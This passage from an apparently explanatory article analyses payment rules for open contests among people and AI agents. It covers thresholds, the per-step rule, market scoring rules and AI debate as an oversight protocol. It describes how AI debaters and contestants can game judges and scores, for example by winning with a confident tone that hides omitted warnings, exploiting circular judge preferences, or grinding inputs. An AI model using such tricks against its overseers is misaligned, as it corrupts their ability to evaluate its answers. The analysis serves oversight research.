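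That comparison probably undervalues the inventions because it measures only time saved within the contest. Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights during training, was the only invention among the first 20 records, and the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. METR also warns that the record history leaves out failed attempts.

The failed experiments behind a small gain matter when judging it. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports cutting the record by 0.6 seconds, or 0.7 per cent, to 81.2 seconds after dozens of failed experiments. If credit required a gain of at least one per cent, this work would have earned none. A five per cent threshold would have exceeded the average gain per record.

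A higher threshold would have given contributors a reason to keep small improvements private until they had enough to clear it, and others could not have built on those improvements in the meantime. The designer also can't reliably choose a threshold from recent progress. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a record that stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell to two minutes and 20 seconds.

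### The Ladder method

Blum and Hardt had already proposed ignoring small gains, for a different purpose, in *The Ladder* (2015). In many machine-learning contests, contestants predict the answers to hidden test questions and see their score after each attempt. They can use the scores to fit the test without learning anything useful. For yes-or-no questions, a contestant can submit many random sets of answers, keep the sets that score above 50 per cent and combine them by majority vote. The combined answers do well on the leaderboard but no better than chance on new questions.

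The Ladder limits what contestants can learn from their scores. It updates the displayed best score only when a submission beats it by more than a fixed step, and rounds the new score to a multiple of that step. Suppose the best error rate is 0.25 and the step is 0.01. A contestant who reaches 0.243 still sees 0.25, while one who reaches 0.238 sees 0.24. This hides many small gains that come from luck. Blum and Hardt proved that with a suitable step, the leaderboard's error grows very slowly as the number of submissions rises, even when contestants choose each submission in response to earlier scores.

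They also proposed a version that sets the step automatically. It compares a submission's errors with those of the current best, question by question, and requires a gain larger than the estimated noise in that difference. This resembles the matched comparison of Parameter Golf entries above.

Thresholds could not protect the 2026 contests in the same way. EinsteinArena publishes its verifiers, and OpenAI gave contestants the data and the scoring program, so agents in both contests could measure tiny gains on their own machines. In these contests, a threshold decides who receives first place but does not limit what contestants learn. This matters less on EinsteinArena, where a better score is usually a better mathematical result and there is no hidden test to fit.

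### When a copier can afford the threshold

If an entry must beat the leader by at least δ to take first place, and the score can improve by G in total, then the lead can change at most G/δ times. Parameter Golf's best accepted score was 0.168 bits per byte below the starting model's 1.2244. That allows at most 23 lead changes if δ is Mintlify's figure of 0.0072, or 73 if it is the per-token figure of 0.0023.

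But a copier who clears the threshold still takes the whole place. In the earlier example, a copier took the whole prize of 10 by adding 0.1 to a pioneer's answer of quality 10. Suppose the sponsor requires an improvement of 1. If each further unit of quality costs 1, the copier spends 1, nets 9 and leaves the pioneer with the same loss of 6. To make copying unprofitable, the sponsor would have to require an improvement of 10, which would double the quality of the pioneer's answer.

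The threshold works better if the cost of an improvement rises steeply with its size. If an improvement of δ costs 10δ², an improvement of 0.1 still costs 0.1, but an improvement of 1 costs 10, which is the whole prize. A threshold of 1 then protects the pioneer, but the sponsor gives up every improvement smaller than 1. In the NanoGPT speedrun, small improvements made up much of the progress.

The right threshold therefore depends on how much work the next improvement takes, which the designer usually doesn't know and which changes as agents get better. Raising δ also does nothing for a pioneer when a successful copier reuses their work. To protect the pioneer's reward, the sponsor has to divide the money differently, for example by paying each contributor for the progress they added. Researchers have tried this rule on the records of past contests.

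## Paying each contribution only for the progress it adds

In November 2026, Zanolini and Le published the fullest study so far of how to divide money among people and AI agents who build on one another's entries. They assume that anyone can open any number of accounts, that every accepted entry becomes public immediately, and that no referee decides who deserves what, so the payment rule itself has to withstand undercutting, splitting and fake identities.

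### Five rules applied to one contest

In the three-person example given earlier, call the first solver Carol, who adds 4, and the second Alice, who adds 10 in two steps of 5 before the copier adds 0.01. The study compares five rules:

- winner-take-all pays $1,000 for the best entry;
- top-two prizes pay $600 and $400 to the accounts with the largest total gains;
- a raffle divides $600 equally among accounts with a total gain of at least 3;
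- a bonus rule pays $100 per unit of progress plus $50 per accepted step;
- the per-step rule pays $100 per unit of progress and nothing else.

| Rule | Carol | Alice | Copier | Alice's gain from using two accounts | Alice's gain from cutting one step in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Top-two prizes | $400 | $600 | $0 | $400 | $0 |
| Raffle | $300 | $300 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
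| Bonus per step | $450 | $1,100 | $51 | $0 | $50 |
| Per-step rule | $400 | $1,000 | $1 | $0 | $0 |

The last two columns show how much more Alice could earn by using two accounts if the copier did not take part. Under top-two prizes, each of her accounts has a gain of 5, which beats Carol's 4, so Alice takes the full $1,000. In the raffle, her second account turns two shares of $300 into three of $200, and she collects two of them, for $400 instead of $300.

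Top-two prizes and the raffle pay the copier nothing because both depend on the total each account added, which for the copier is 0.01. So a rank-based rule can resist this kind of undercutting if it ranks people by their own gains and not by the quality of their latest entry. Later entrants who add more than 4 can still push Carol out of the prizes.

The per-step rule also solves the problem in the earlier example of the pioneer who spent 6 on an answer of quality 10. At a price of 1 per unit of quality, the pioneer earns 10 and nets 4, whether or not anyone copies the answer. The copier spends 0.1 to add 0.1, earns 0.1 and nets nothing. Someone who can make the same improvement for less will still make it, so the sponsor doesn't need a minimum improvement threshold, which would discard small gains.

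### Why splitting gains nothing

Suppose a rule pays r(y, z) for raising the score from y to z. A solver who raises it from y to w could instead stop at z on the way and submit two steps. To make this choice irrelevant, the rule must satisfy

r(y, w) = r(y, z) + r(z, w).

Let s₀ be the score at the start of the contest, and let Φ(x) = r(s₀, x) be the payment for going from the start to x in one step. Setting y = s₀ in the equation gives Φ(w) = Φ(z) + r(z, w), and therefore

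pay = Φ(new score) − Φ(old score).

This is the per-step rule, and Φ is its price curve, which the sponsor fixes before the contest. In the example, Φ(x) = $100 × x. In the total payment, each intermediate value of Φ is added once and subtracted once, so only the last value minus the first remains (a telescoping sum). Carol, Alice and the copier together receive $400 + $500 + $500 + $1 = $1,401, which is Φ(14.01) − Φ(0). The sponsor can stay within a budget by choosing a price curve that never exceeds it.

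Nobody gains by using fake identities, because the payment formula doesn't use account names. Copying Alice's work doesn't reduce her payment, which depends only on the scores before and after her own steps. The copier has to start from the current record, so a copy with a small addition counts as a small step.

The derivation goes from the requirement to the formula, so it also proves the converse. Among rules that depend only on a step's start and end, only the per-step rules ensure that solvers never gain by splitting or merging steps. If the reward were the square of each gain, one step of 10 would earn 100 but ten steps of 1 would earn only 10 in total, so solvers would hold back small improvements until they could submit them together. If the reward were the square root, solvers would split large improvements into small steps.

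The converse assumes that solvers can stop at any intermediate score without extra work. Someone who has proved a mathematical bound can easily publish a weaker one first, but someone who has found a faster training program may have no partly improved version to submit. When solvers have fewer ways to split an improvement into smaller steps, more reward rules give them no reason to split it. Winner-take-all, top-two prizes and the raffle also don't reward a solver for splitting an improvement under one name, but they fail because of copiers or extra accounts.

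The formula does not specify the shape of Φ, and the choice can greatly change how the money is divided. Using the history of the NanoGPT speedrun, Zanolini and Le calculate that a fixed price per second saved would give the first ten steps 85 per cent of the budget. A price based on the logarithm of the time, which pays the same for equal percentage improvements, would give them 43 per cent.

Rewards are harder to set for EinsteinArena's 594-sphere problem. A fixed payment per unit of overlap removed would have given KawaiiCorgi almost nothing for the last step, which made the arrangement valid. The sponsor could reward a valid result by making Φ jump at zero overlap. But whoever reached zero first would collect the whole jump, even if a rival had done nearly all the work, so that part of the reward would still be winner-take-all.

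### From shared forecasts to shared models

The per-step rule comes from methods for paying forecasters. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gave probability r to the outcome that occurred receives b × ln r plus a constant, where b sets the size of the stakes. Forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting the probabilities they believe. If several forecasters respond, however, the sponsor has to pay them all and still has no single forecast.

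Hanson (2003) proposed in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that forecasters share one scoring rule in sequence. The market displays a current forecast that anyone may change, and whoever changes it earns the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. Suppose the displayed chance of rain starts at 50 per cent and b is $100. One forecaster raises it to 80 per cent, and another then raises it to 81 per cent.

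| Change | Pay if it rains | Pay if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | $47.00 | −$91.63 |
| 80% to 81% | $1.24 | −$5.13 |
| Total | $48.24 | −$96.76 |

If the second forecaster has no new information and also believes that the chance is 80 per cent, they lose about three cents on average by adding a point. A small change pays only if it brings the forecast closer to the truth. Hanson (2007) shows in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that the sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people made changes in between. In the rain example, the sponsor can never lose more than $69.31. The forecasters can lose money too, so they have to put down a deposit.

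Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, applied this idea to machine-learning contests. They criticised the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million to the first team to improve Netflix's predictions of film ratings by 10 per cent. Second place earned nothing, so teams had good reason to hide their methods, and the rules gave no credit for an improvement of 9.9 per cent. Two teams passed the target with the same score, and the one that had submitted 20 minutes earlier won.

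In the proposed contest, the sponsor publishes a current model and participants bet on changes to it. When betting closes, the sponsor reveals test data, and each participant earns the amount by which their change reduced the model's error on those data. Participants deposit enough to cover the loss if their change makes the model worse. They must also publish a change to bet on it, so they improve a shared model while competing for money.

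The sponsor still has to choose a price. Abernethy and Frongillo consider a firm that pays $1 to store each bit of data and wants a more compact code. If it pays participants $1 for every bit they save, its average total cost stays the same whether their code is good or bad. If it pays 50 cents per bit, it keeps half the savings.

*Informational Substitutes* (2017) notes that the proposal came without results on how strategic participants would behave. One concern is that the payments could affect when people submit. Suppose two people each hold an improvement worth 1 unit alone, and the two together are worth 5. At $100 per unit, whoever submits first earns $100 and whoever follows earns $400, so both would rather wait. If the two improvements do the same job, the first to submit earns the whole payment, so both will hurry. Zanolini and Le don't settle this question either, because they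 examine each trick with everyone else's steps held fixed.

### Replaying a $20,000 contest

To test the rules on real work, Zanolini and Le replayed a record from the Quantum Safe Bitcoin challenge (QSB), which closed in October 2026. On its "pinning" track, solvers sped up part of a defence against quantum attacks. Over three weeks they raised the speed from 198 million to 1,036 million candidates checked per second on one graphics processor. The record contains 44 accepted steps by 27 solvers. Three of the solvers worked for the sponsoring firms and could not win prizes, so the replay divides $20,000 among the other 24.

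QSB had announced top-three prizes for each of two periods and a $6,000 raffle, which it split equally among solvers who had improved the best speed by at least 3 per cent. The replay applies this schedule and three other rules to the same steps. For each trick, the table shows the most any solver could have gained or, for pooling, the most any pair of solvers could have gained. The last column adds an imaginary copier who takes the final program and improves it by the smallest amount in the record.

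| Rule | Fake identities | Two solvers pooling steps under one name | Cutting one step in two | Copier's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QSB's published prizes | $4,167 | $3,286 | $0 | $0 |
| Winner-take-all | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Bonus of $487.80 per step | $0 | $0 | $488 | $487.80 |
| Per-step rule | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2.48 |

Under QSB's prizes, the winner of the second period could have used two accounts to take first and second place and received $9,600 instead of $6,000. Zanolini and Le do not suggest that anyone did this. The copier gets nothing under these prizes because such a small gain doesn't qualify for the raffle. A copier who improved the final speed by 0.42 per cent would have qualified and received $315.79, reducing the other qualifiers' shares.

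With a fixed price, the per-step rule would also have spread the money more widely. The three best-paid solvers would have received 48 per cent of it, compared with 67 per cent under the published prizes. But this result depends on excluding the sponsors' staff, one of whom raised the speed by 159 per cent in a single step on the second day. If staff had been eligible, that person would have earned $8,882 for this step alone, or 44 per cent of the budget.

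QSB's organisers noticed that "early entrants can take very large gains simply by being first", and they reset the baseline after the first week. The per-step rule pays for progress regardless of difficulty, so it rewards whoever reaches the easy gains first. The replay can't show whether solvers would have worked differently under another rule, since it only divides the money for work they had already done.

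It also treats the recorded speeds as exact. The imaginary copier's improvement is about 0.005 per cent of the final speed, while the noise in a single measurement was about 0.31 per cent, so QSB's actual test could not have distinguished the copier's program from an exact copy.

### Paying for luck

Zanolini and Le measured how often a noisy test rewards a change that does nothing. They trained a small language model for five minutes at a time and scored it in thousandths of a bit per byte. They renamed a variable in the training program, which can't affect the result, and compared one run of the renamed version with one run of the original. In 20 comparisons, the renamed version scored better 8 times. At $100 per thousandth of a bit per byte, the sponsor would have paid $8,480 for the renaming.

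More runs make such payments rarer but don't eliminate them. With normally distributed noise, a useless change can by luck produce any set of scores that a real improvement can, though usually less often. A rule that pays for some of those scores will therefore sometimes pay for a useless change. If the rule never takes money from participants, nothing offsets these payments, so useless changes earn more than zero on average. Zanolini and Le prove that a rule that never takes money from participants can pay useless changes nothing on average only if it pays everyone nothing.

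The first part of their two-part remedy is to measure every accepted change again and base the payment on the new runs. Changes that pass a noisy test have usually benefited from luck, so the runs used to accept them overstate their value. In one simulation, those runs showed 6,974 thousandths of progress when the true amount was 3,194.

The second part is an entry fee for every submission, accepted or not. The fee has to be at least

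b = p₀ × λ × s / √(2π),

where p₀ is the chance that a useless change passes the test, λ is the price per unit of progress and s is the standard deviation of the difference measured on the new runs. The factor s/√(2π) is the average payment due to luck, in units of progress, once a useless change has passed. In the simulated contest, p₀ was 0.159, λ was $31.47 and s was about 31, which makes the fee $61.78.

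The contest had a budget of $20,000 and 20 honest participants, each with two submissions. A cheat also entered 100 copies of the current best program, hoping that some would pass. The cheat received $16,707 on average when the sponsor based payment on the deciding runs, and $6,172 when the sponsor based it on new runs. With the fee, the cheat lost about $5, which is indistinguishable from breaking even. Honest participants each paid about $124 in fees and earned about $1,005.

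The proof that the fee works assumes that:

- honest verifiers carry out the runs;
- errors are independent and follow a normal distribution;
- no program's scores vary more than a limit that the sponsor set in advance;
- the price per unit is fixed, and so is the largest number of attempts a cheat will make.

The limit on variation is the weakest of these assumptions, because participants write the programs and can make their scores more erratic. When the useless programs' scores varied twice as much as planned, the cheat made $10,036 despite the fee. Among the training programs Zanolini and Le tested, the standard deviation ranged from 11 to 112 thousandths of a bit. A fee that allowed for the most variable program would be about $422, and paying it twice would take 84 per cent of an honest participant's pay.

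The fee also works only on average, because payments on new runs no longer telescope exactly. In 35 to 42 per cent of the simulated contests, the sponsor paid out more than the budget and fees combined. Scaling down every payment would keep the sponsor within budget, but later entrants could then reduce what earlier ones receive.

Abernethy and Frongillo proposed a deposit, which would let the sponsor charge participants for changes that worsen the measured result. But if accounts are free to open, a participant can abandon one that owes money, so the deposit has to cover nearly all possible losses. In the simulated contest, it would be about $3,260 per accepted step, twice what an average step earns.

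### Paying for work that helped others

The per-step rule pays for the immediate gain from a change but not for the later gains it makes possible. Suppose one solver's change raises the score by 1 unit. Three later changes by other people raise it by 4 units each, but without the first change they would have raised it by only 1 unit each. The first change accounts for 9 of the 12 later units, but at $100 per unit, the first solver earns only $100.

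Asking solvers whose work they used and rewarding the people they name gives solvers a reason to answer dishonestly. Suppose each mention is worth $50. If the sponsor pays, a solver can name an entry from their own second account and collect the money. If the solver who makes the mention has to pay, they can save $50 by naming no one.

Zanolini and Le prove that no payment scheme avoids this problem when the sponsor cannot tell who owns which account or who actually used whose work. Let E be the change in the earlier solver's pay when a later solver names them, and L the change in the later solver's pay. Honest people shouldn't lose by naming a source, so L must be at least 0. Someone who owns both accounts shouldn't profit from a false mention, so E + L must be at most 0. Together these conditions mean E can't be positive.

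With a penalty of h for hiding a source and f for a false mention, L can be as low as −h and E + L as high as f, so a mention can be worth up to h + f. The sponsor can therefore pay no more for claimed credit than a person would lose by lying about it.

A second approach measures how much one change depends on another. Take a program that contains changes c and d, and score four versions of it:

| Version | Score |
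|---|---|
| With both changes | 5 |
| With c only | 1 |
| With d only | 1 |
| With neither | 0 |

Changes c and d produce 5 units together but only 1 unit each on their own, so their interaction is worth 3. If d came later, its owner pays c's owner half of that value as a royalty, or $150 at $100 per unit. In the example of the three later changes, the first solver would receive $550 in total and each of the others would keep $250. If changes interact only in pairs, half is the only share that stops a solver from gaining by splitting up changes and choosing when to submit the pieces. It also gives each change its Shapley value.

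The later solver has to pay the royalty. If the sponsor paid it, someone with a change worth 6 could split it into two halves worth 1 each on their own, submit them from two accounts and collect an extra $200 for the interaction.

Copying defeats this scheme as well. Suppose a change worth 4 is already in the program, and a follower submits an improvement worth 2 together with a renamed copy of the earlier change. When the verifiers remove the original, the copy does the same job, so the two changes seem to overlap. The half-share rule then deducts half of the overlap from the original author's credit, and the follower receives 4 while the author receives only 2. A version that ignores negative interactions avoids this deduction, but the copy can still hide that the follower's improvement depends on the earlier work.

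The royalty also requires programs that still run after someone removes a part. Zanolini and Le tested this on better.codes, a contest in which solvers prove security bounds and the proof checker Lean verifies them. They took 24 pairs of consecutive entries in which the later proof used something the earlier solver had written. All 24 later proofs compiled as submitted. Without the earlier solver's parts, 22 failed to compile and the other two ran past a one-hour limit.

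These failures don't show that the later solvers needed the earlier work. In one pair, the deleted material was an alias and a three-line lemma, which anyone could have rewritten. A sponsor who treated every failure as proof of complete dependence would overpay the earlier author in such cases, and followers could avoid the charge by rewriting what they used.

Even when removal works, the measurement needs many training runs because it combines four noisy scores. Zanolini and Le estimate that detecting an interaction worth 1 per cent of the score takes about 132 runs. They predicted in advance that one pair of changes would show a clearly positive interaction. After 40 runs, their 95 per cent interval was −13.5 to 154.8 thousandths of a bit, so they could not rule out zero. They leave open how to reward enabling work.

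### What an AI oversight scheme would need

An oversight scheme that uses the per-step rule needs a score that participants can raise only by improving the work. Exact scoring doesn't guarantee this. In ECDSA.Fail, a contest to design circuits for quantum computers, the submitted circuit determined which 9,024 inputs the organisers tested. Entrants could change a meaningless number in the submission until it produced favourable inputs. Zanolini and Le report that 19 of 400 accepted entries did this, and suggest drawing the inputs after submission.

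In debate and critique, the score comes from a judge the participants are trying to persuade. The per-step rule would therefore reward them for raising the judge's opinion of the answer, whether or not the answer improved. Repeating the judgement reduces random error but not a consistent preference, such as one for a confident tone.

If the judge gives each answer a fixed score, telescoping limits the damage from bias in those scores. Suppose a confident tone adds 0.5 to any answer's score. The first participant to adopt it receives a reward of 0.5, and later participants who keep it receive nothing more for it. If the judge instead compares pairs of answers, it may prefer answer B to A, C to B and A to C, and a scheme that rewards each apparent improvement would then reward participants for repeatedly cycling through the same three answers. The per-step rule therefore needs a score for each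 answer, even though AI judges are often more stable when they compare two answers directly.

One advantage of model training over a public contest is that a developer can give a model a negative reward without collecting a deposit. If the reward for each change is its measured gain or loss on new runs, a useless change earns zero on average, so the developer needs no entry fee. This works only if the judge's errors average zero and the training algorithm preserves the size of the rewards. GRPO in its common form does not preserve reward size.

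People can check part of the work and give it a trusted score. Abernethy and Frongillo suggest that a firm could ask for predictions on a large batch of data, have people label a small sample and pay participants based on that sample. Participants don't know which items the firm will check, so they have reason to do well on all of them. This method works better for tasks with many similar items, such as sorting documents, than for a single research plan.

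Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that never learns the true answer. Agents estimate the probability that a statement is true, one after another, and each sees all the earlier estimates. After every report, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few agents receive a flat fee, and the final estimate takes the place of the truth in scoring everyone else. If that estimate is R, an agent who moved the forecast from p to q earns

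R ln(q/p) + (1 − R) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose the final estimate is 80 per cent. An agent who moves the forecast from 50 to 70 per cent earns 0.167, and another who then moves it from 70 to 71 per cent earns 0.005. Agents earn little for small additions, as under Hanson's rule, but here no one has to verify the statement.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no agent gains by lying if the others are honest. The final agent can stand in for the truth because it has seen everyone's estimates and has information of its own. The proof requires rational agents who start from the same prior beliefs and whose private information is independent given the true answer. Copies of one language model are unlikely to meet the last condition, since they tend to make the same mistakes. If the final agent shares a mistake with the others, the market rewards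 the others for moving towards that mistake.

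## What the debate and market-making proposals reward

In debate, the judge names a winner instead of scoring each answer. Irving and colleagues set out the original rules in 2018 as a game between two AI models:

1. Both models see a question.
2. Each model states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model won.
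5. The game is zero-sum, so each model tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick the model that made the most useful true statement. The proposal assumes that telling a lie is harder than refuting one. If so, two well-trained models should both argue honestly, and a developer can skip the debate and use the answers from step 2.

A narrow win earns the same reward as a clear one, but some questions leave more room for narrow wins. In one example from the proposal, the models debate whether to interview a job applicant called Eve. Since the only answers are yes and no, neither model can win with a slightly better answer. If both say yes, the judge must still pick a winner, so a slightly better argument can decide the debate. Researchers can prevent the models from giving the same answer by assigning them opposite sides.

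Open-ended questions leave much more room for a rival to win with a slightly better answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) uses choosing a restaurant for dinner as an example of a question that debate might answer. The model whose suggestion the person approves gets the reward. There are many restaurants, so a rival can usually find one slightly better than the first suggestion.

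### Does competition by small steps reach the best answer?

The main defence of debate, which the vacation example illustrates, is that a rival will beat any answer it can. If Alice answers first and Bob second, the threat that Bob will win with even a tiny improvement should push Alice to give the best answer she can find.

To test this, suppose quality runs from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 and the judge sees every difference. The winner gets a reward of 10, which the models split if they tie.

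| Order of answers | Finding better answers is free | Each unit of quality costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer at once | Both give 10 | Each averages about 5, and the better answer averages about 6.7 |
| Bob sees Alice's answer first | Both give 10 | Alice gives 0 and Bob gives 0.1 |

When search is free, the defence works for both orders. An answer of 10 can't lose, and any lower answer can.

When finding better answers takes more effort and both models answer at once, a model that always gives an answer of quality 7 loses to one that gives 7.1. In equilibrium, each model picks a quality at random, with every level about equally likely. An answer of quality q then wins with probability q/10 and earns an average reward of q, which equals the effort of finding it, so no other choice does better. Competition still produces good answers, though usually not the best one.

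When Bob can see Alice's answer, he can undercut her as the copier undercut the pioneer, so she has no reason to spend anything. Even if he had to start from scratch, he would gain by beating any answer that costs clearly less than the reward. If Alice pays 10 for the best possible answer and Bob copies it, they tie and she loses 5.

This outcome is worse for users than Bob's tiny improvement suggests. If the developer skips the debate after training and uses the model that learned to answer first, users get an answer of quality 0.

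A developer may penalise long reasoning during training, so extra effort can lower an AI model's reward. A model with a limited number of words for reasoning also has to divide them between looking for a better answer and preparing its arguments.

Free search doesn't guarantee fast progress either, because a debater can't keep improving its answer during a debate. In the vacation example, Alice names Alaska and Bob names Bali. Irving and colleagues say that if Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. Each debate therefore contains at most one improvement, and further progress has to come over many rounds of training. Going from 7 to 10 in steps of 0.1 takes 30 improvements.

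Simultaneous answers encourage larger improvements. Suppose a rival's answers have scores spread evenly between 6 and 8. An answer that scores 7.1 wins about 55 per cent of the time, while one that scores above 8 always wins. If Bob has already seen that Alice's answer scores 7, he wins with 7.1 as surely as with 10 and has no reason to look for a better answer.

In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues found that moving second also helps when neither side can improve on the other's answer. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six of its pixels to a neural network judge. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. When the liar could change its claim during the game, the honest program won 81.5 per cent of games moving second and 67.4 per cent moving first. When the liar had to state its claim in advance, the figures were 90.4 and 87.4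 per cent. Requiring this commitment reduced the advantage of moving second from 14 percentage points to 3.

The proposal suggests three ways to deal with an unfair speaking order. The models can make their statements simultaneously, they can play two debates with the order reversed in the second, or the judge can give bonus points to the side with the worse position. Simultaneous statements address undercutting most directly.

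### When the better answer loses

The defence also works only if the debate has enough turns to show which answer is better. After Bob names Bali, Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Alaska wins if the debate ends after Alice's objection, but Bali wins if it ends after Bob's reply. Irving and colleagues treat such swings as a warning sign if they continue to the end of a debate. The organisers can detect them by asking the judge for an opinion after each statement.

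In *How should AI debate be judged?*, abramdemski (2020) asked other researchers what the judge should do about unfinished arguments. Christiano replied that when the debate's time runs out, the judge goes with their best guess. In a short debate, a small edge in first impressions can therefore matter more than a larger advantage that takes several turns to explain.

Apart from the noise described earlier, a judge may be unable to rank two answers at all. Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare. To win, Bob would have to show that Bali has an advantage that nothing about Alaska offsets. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward justified admissions of ignorance, which would stop a model from winning on a meaningless difference. But if judges accept such admissions too easily, both models will learn to say that nobody can know.

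Small differences in presentation cause more trouble. Suppose a confident tone makes an answer look 0.5 better but reduces its real quality by 0.3, because the model leaves out warnings. A confident answer of quality 9.7 then looks like a 10.2 and beats an honest answer of quality 10. Competition by small improvements therefore ends at the answer that looks best to the judge. If the judge's preferences are circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the competition has no stopping point and whoever answers second always wins.

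### Scores that depend on the margin

Irving and colleagues also considered discouraging gambling by replacing the verdict with a score. The judge gives Alice a number between −1 and 1, and Bob gets the same number with the opposite sign. Suppose a debater expects to lose with a score of −0.2, but a misleading argument would bring a 30 per cent chance of winning with 0.1 and a 70 per cent chance of losing with −0.8. The gamble raises the chance of winning from zero to 30 per cent, which a win-or-lose rule rewards, but it lowers the average score from −0.2 to −0.53.

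Scoring debaters by the size of their lead could also make a small edge worth little. If the score were one tenth of the difference in quality, Bob would get 0.01 for answering 7.1 to Alice's 7, and 0.3 for answering 10, so he would have a reason to look for the best answer. But Alice would still get no credit for the first 7 units of quality, because a zero-sum score rewards the difference between the two answers rather than each side's marginal contribution. The judge's task also becomes harder, and Irving and colleagues say it is unclear how to ask people for such scores.

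A design in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, bases the reward on the judge's confidence instead. If the judge is 75 per cent confident that debater A is right, A gets a small positive reward and B a small negative one. This reduces the reward for a doubtful win, but a debater with a tiny edge would still earn almost the full reward if the judge could reliably detect it.

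Another variant in the 2018 proposal uses a new pair of models at each step, and the judge picks a winner from each pair. This comes closer to rewarding individual contributions, and a later model has no reason to defend an earlier model's mistake. But judging a statement in the middle of a debate can be much harder than judging the whole debate, just as a beginner can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

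### When one flaw decides the debate

A debater can also win without offering a better answer than the opponent's. Irving and colleagues want a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments to be enough to win, even if the opponent made several arguments. This keeps debates short, since the models can go straight to their sharpest disagreement.

The drawback is that one weak point can defeat a strong case. Suppose a correct answer has ten independent supporting points, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A critic that finds every error would therefore defeat this answer about 40 per cent of the time, even if the remaining points were enough to support it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study of debates between people, notes that even strong debaters make honest mistakes, such as misreading the story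 under discussion.

To soften the rule, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point. A critic could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. Critics can face limits too. In another example from the proposal, Alice claims a particular lemma contains the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long. If Bob successfully defends that lemma, Alice can't move on to another, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

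*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI tested debate rules with people in the second half of 2019. The debates were about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, because the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer attention away from the weak part of the argument.

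The team then wrote rules that narrow the dispute. Each debater makes a short argument of two to four claims, and the other raises objections. A debater may concede an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or challenge it. The next round covers one challenged objection, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate.

In one illustration, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The debaters narrow the dispute to the primes up to 10 and then to those between 5 and 10, where one counts two and the other counts one. The judge needs to check only that last claim, and a wrong answer loses completely whether it is off by one or by a hundred.

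In the final round, the judge decides whether the claim with the objection added is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. This wording gives a nitpick some chance of success. Suppose one debater claims that the water level stays the same, and the other objects that a little water evaporates. Adding this makes the claim slightly more accurate, although it doesn't affect the answer to the puzzle. The judge can reject the objection only by deciding that it isn't helpful. The first debater can also concede it, which does little harm to their case if the judge recognises the point is minor.

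But concessions can mislead the judge. Barnes and colleagues point out that a debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning benefits from raising any objection more likely than that to succeed. Suppose an objection would succeed 15 per cent of the time. The honest debater has a 90 per cent chance of winning if they concede it and 85 per cent if they challenge it, so they concede. Under the rules, however, the judge must assume that a conceded objection would probably have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this rule was wrong.

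Decisive-flaw rules may also reward real improvements too little. If a debater reduces its false claims from ten to one and still loses, training gives it no reward for the change. Barnes and colleagues worry that this could make honest strategies hard to learn.

A commenter on their post replied that the debater who lies more often should get caught first. Suppose that judges notice every lie, and that the debate ends the first time only one side lies in a round, with that side losing. If A lies in 20 per cent of rounds and B in 10 per cent, A loses about 69 per cent of the time. If B lies in 19 per cent, A loses about 52 per cent of the time. In this example, a debater who is slightly more honest than the other wins slightly more often, even though each debate has only one winner.

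The commenter added that much depends on whether judges reward being "a correct stickler on irrelevant points". A debater about to lose on some point will argue that the point doesn't matter, so the judge must decide what is relevant as well as what is true. If judges count every slip, a model can defend the wrong answer and still win by making fewer trivial mistakes, but if they readily dismiss slips as irrelevant, a dishonest model can go unpunished when its opponent catches it.

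The same problem appears in cross-examination. The OpenAI rules let a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later arguments. To imitate this with people, the commenter suggested asking two teammates the same yes-or-no question and ending the debate if their answers differ. The commenter also noted that a debater could abuse this by asking something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest teammates would disagree.

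### How later protocols limit small errors

Narrowing a dispute works only if the honest debater can tell which part contains the error. Suppose an argument has 1,024 small claims, eight of them false, and neither debater knows which eight. If the honest debater picks half of the remaining claims at random in each round, one claim is left after ten rounds. The chance that it is false is 8 in 1,024, or less than 1 per cent. A dishonest debater can therefore win with an argument that is too large for anyone to check.

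The original theory of debate assumed that an honest debater could carry out an exponentially long computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption with protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many.

One version deals with judgements that involve chance. Alice works through a computation and states a probability for each step, and Bob may stop her if he thinks a probability is wrong. The judge then checks that step by repeated sampling. According to the protocol as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, reproduce it, Alice loses the dispute only if the measured error is at least

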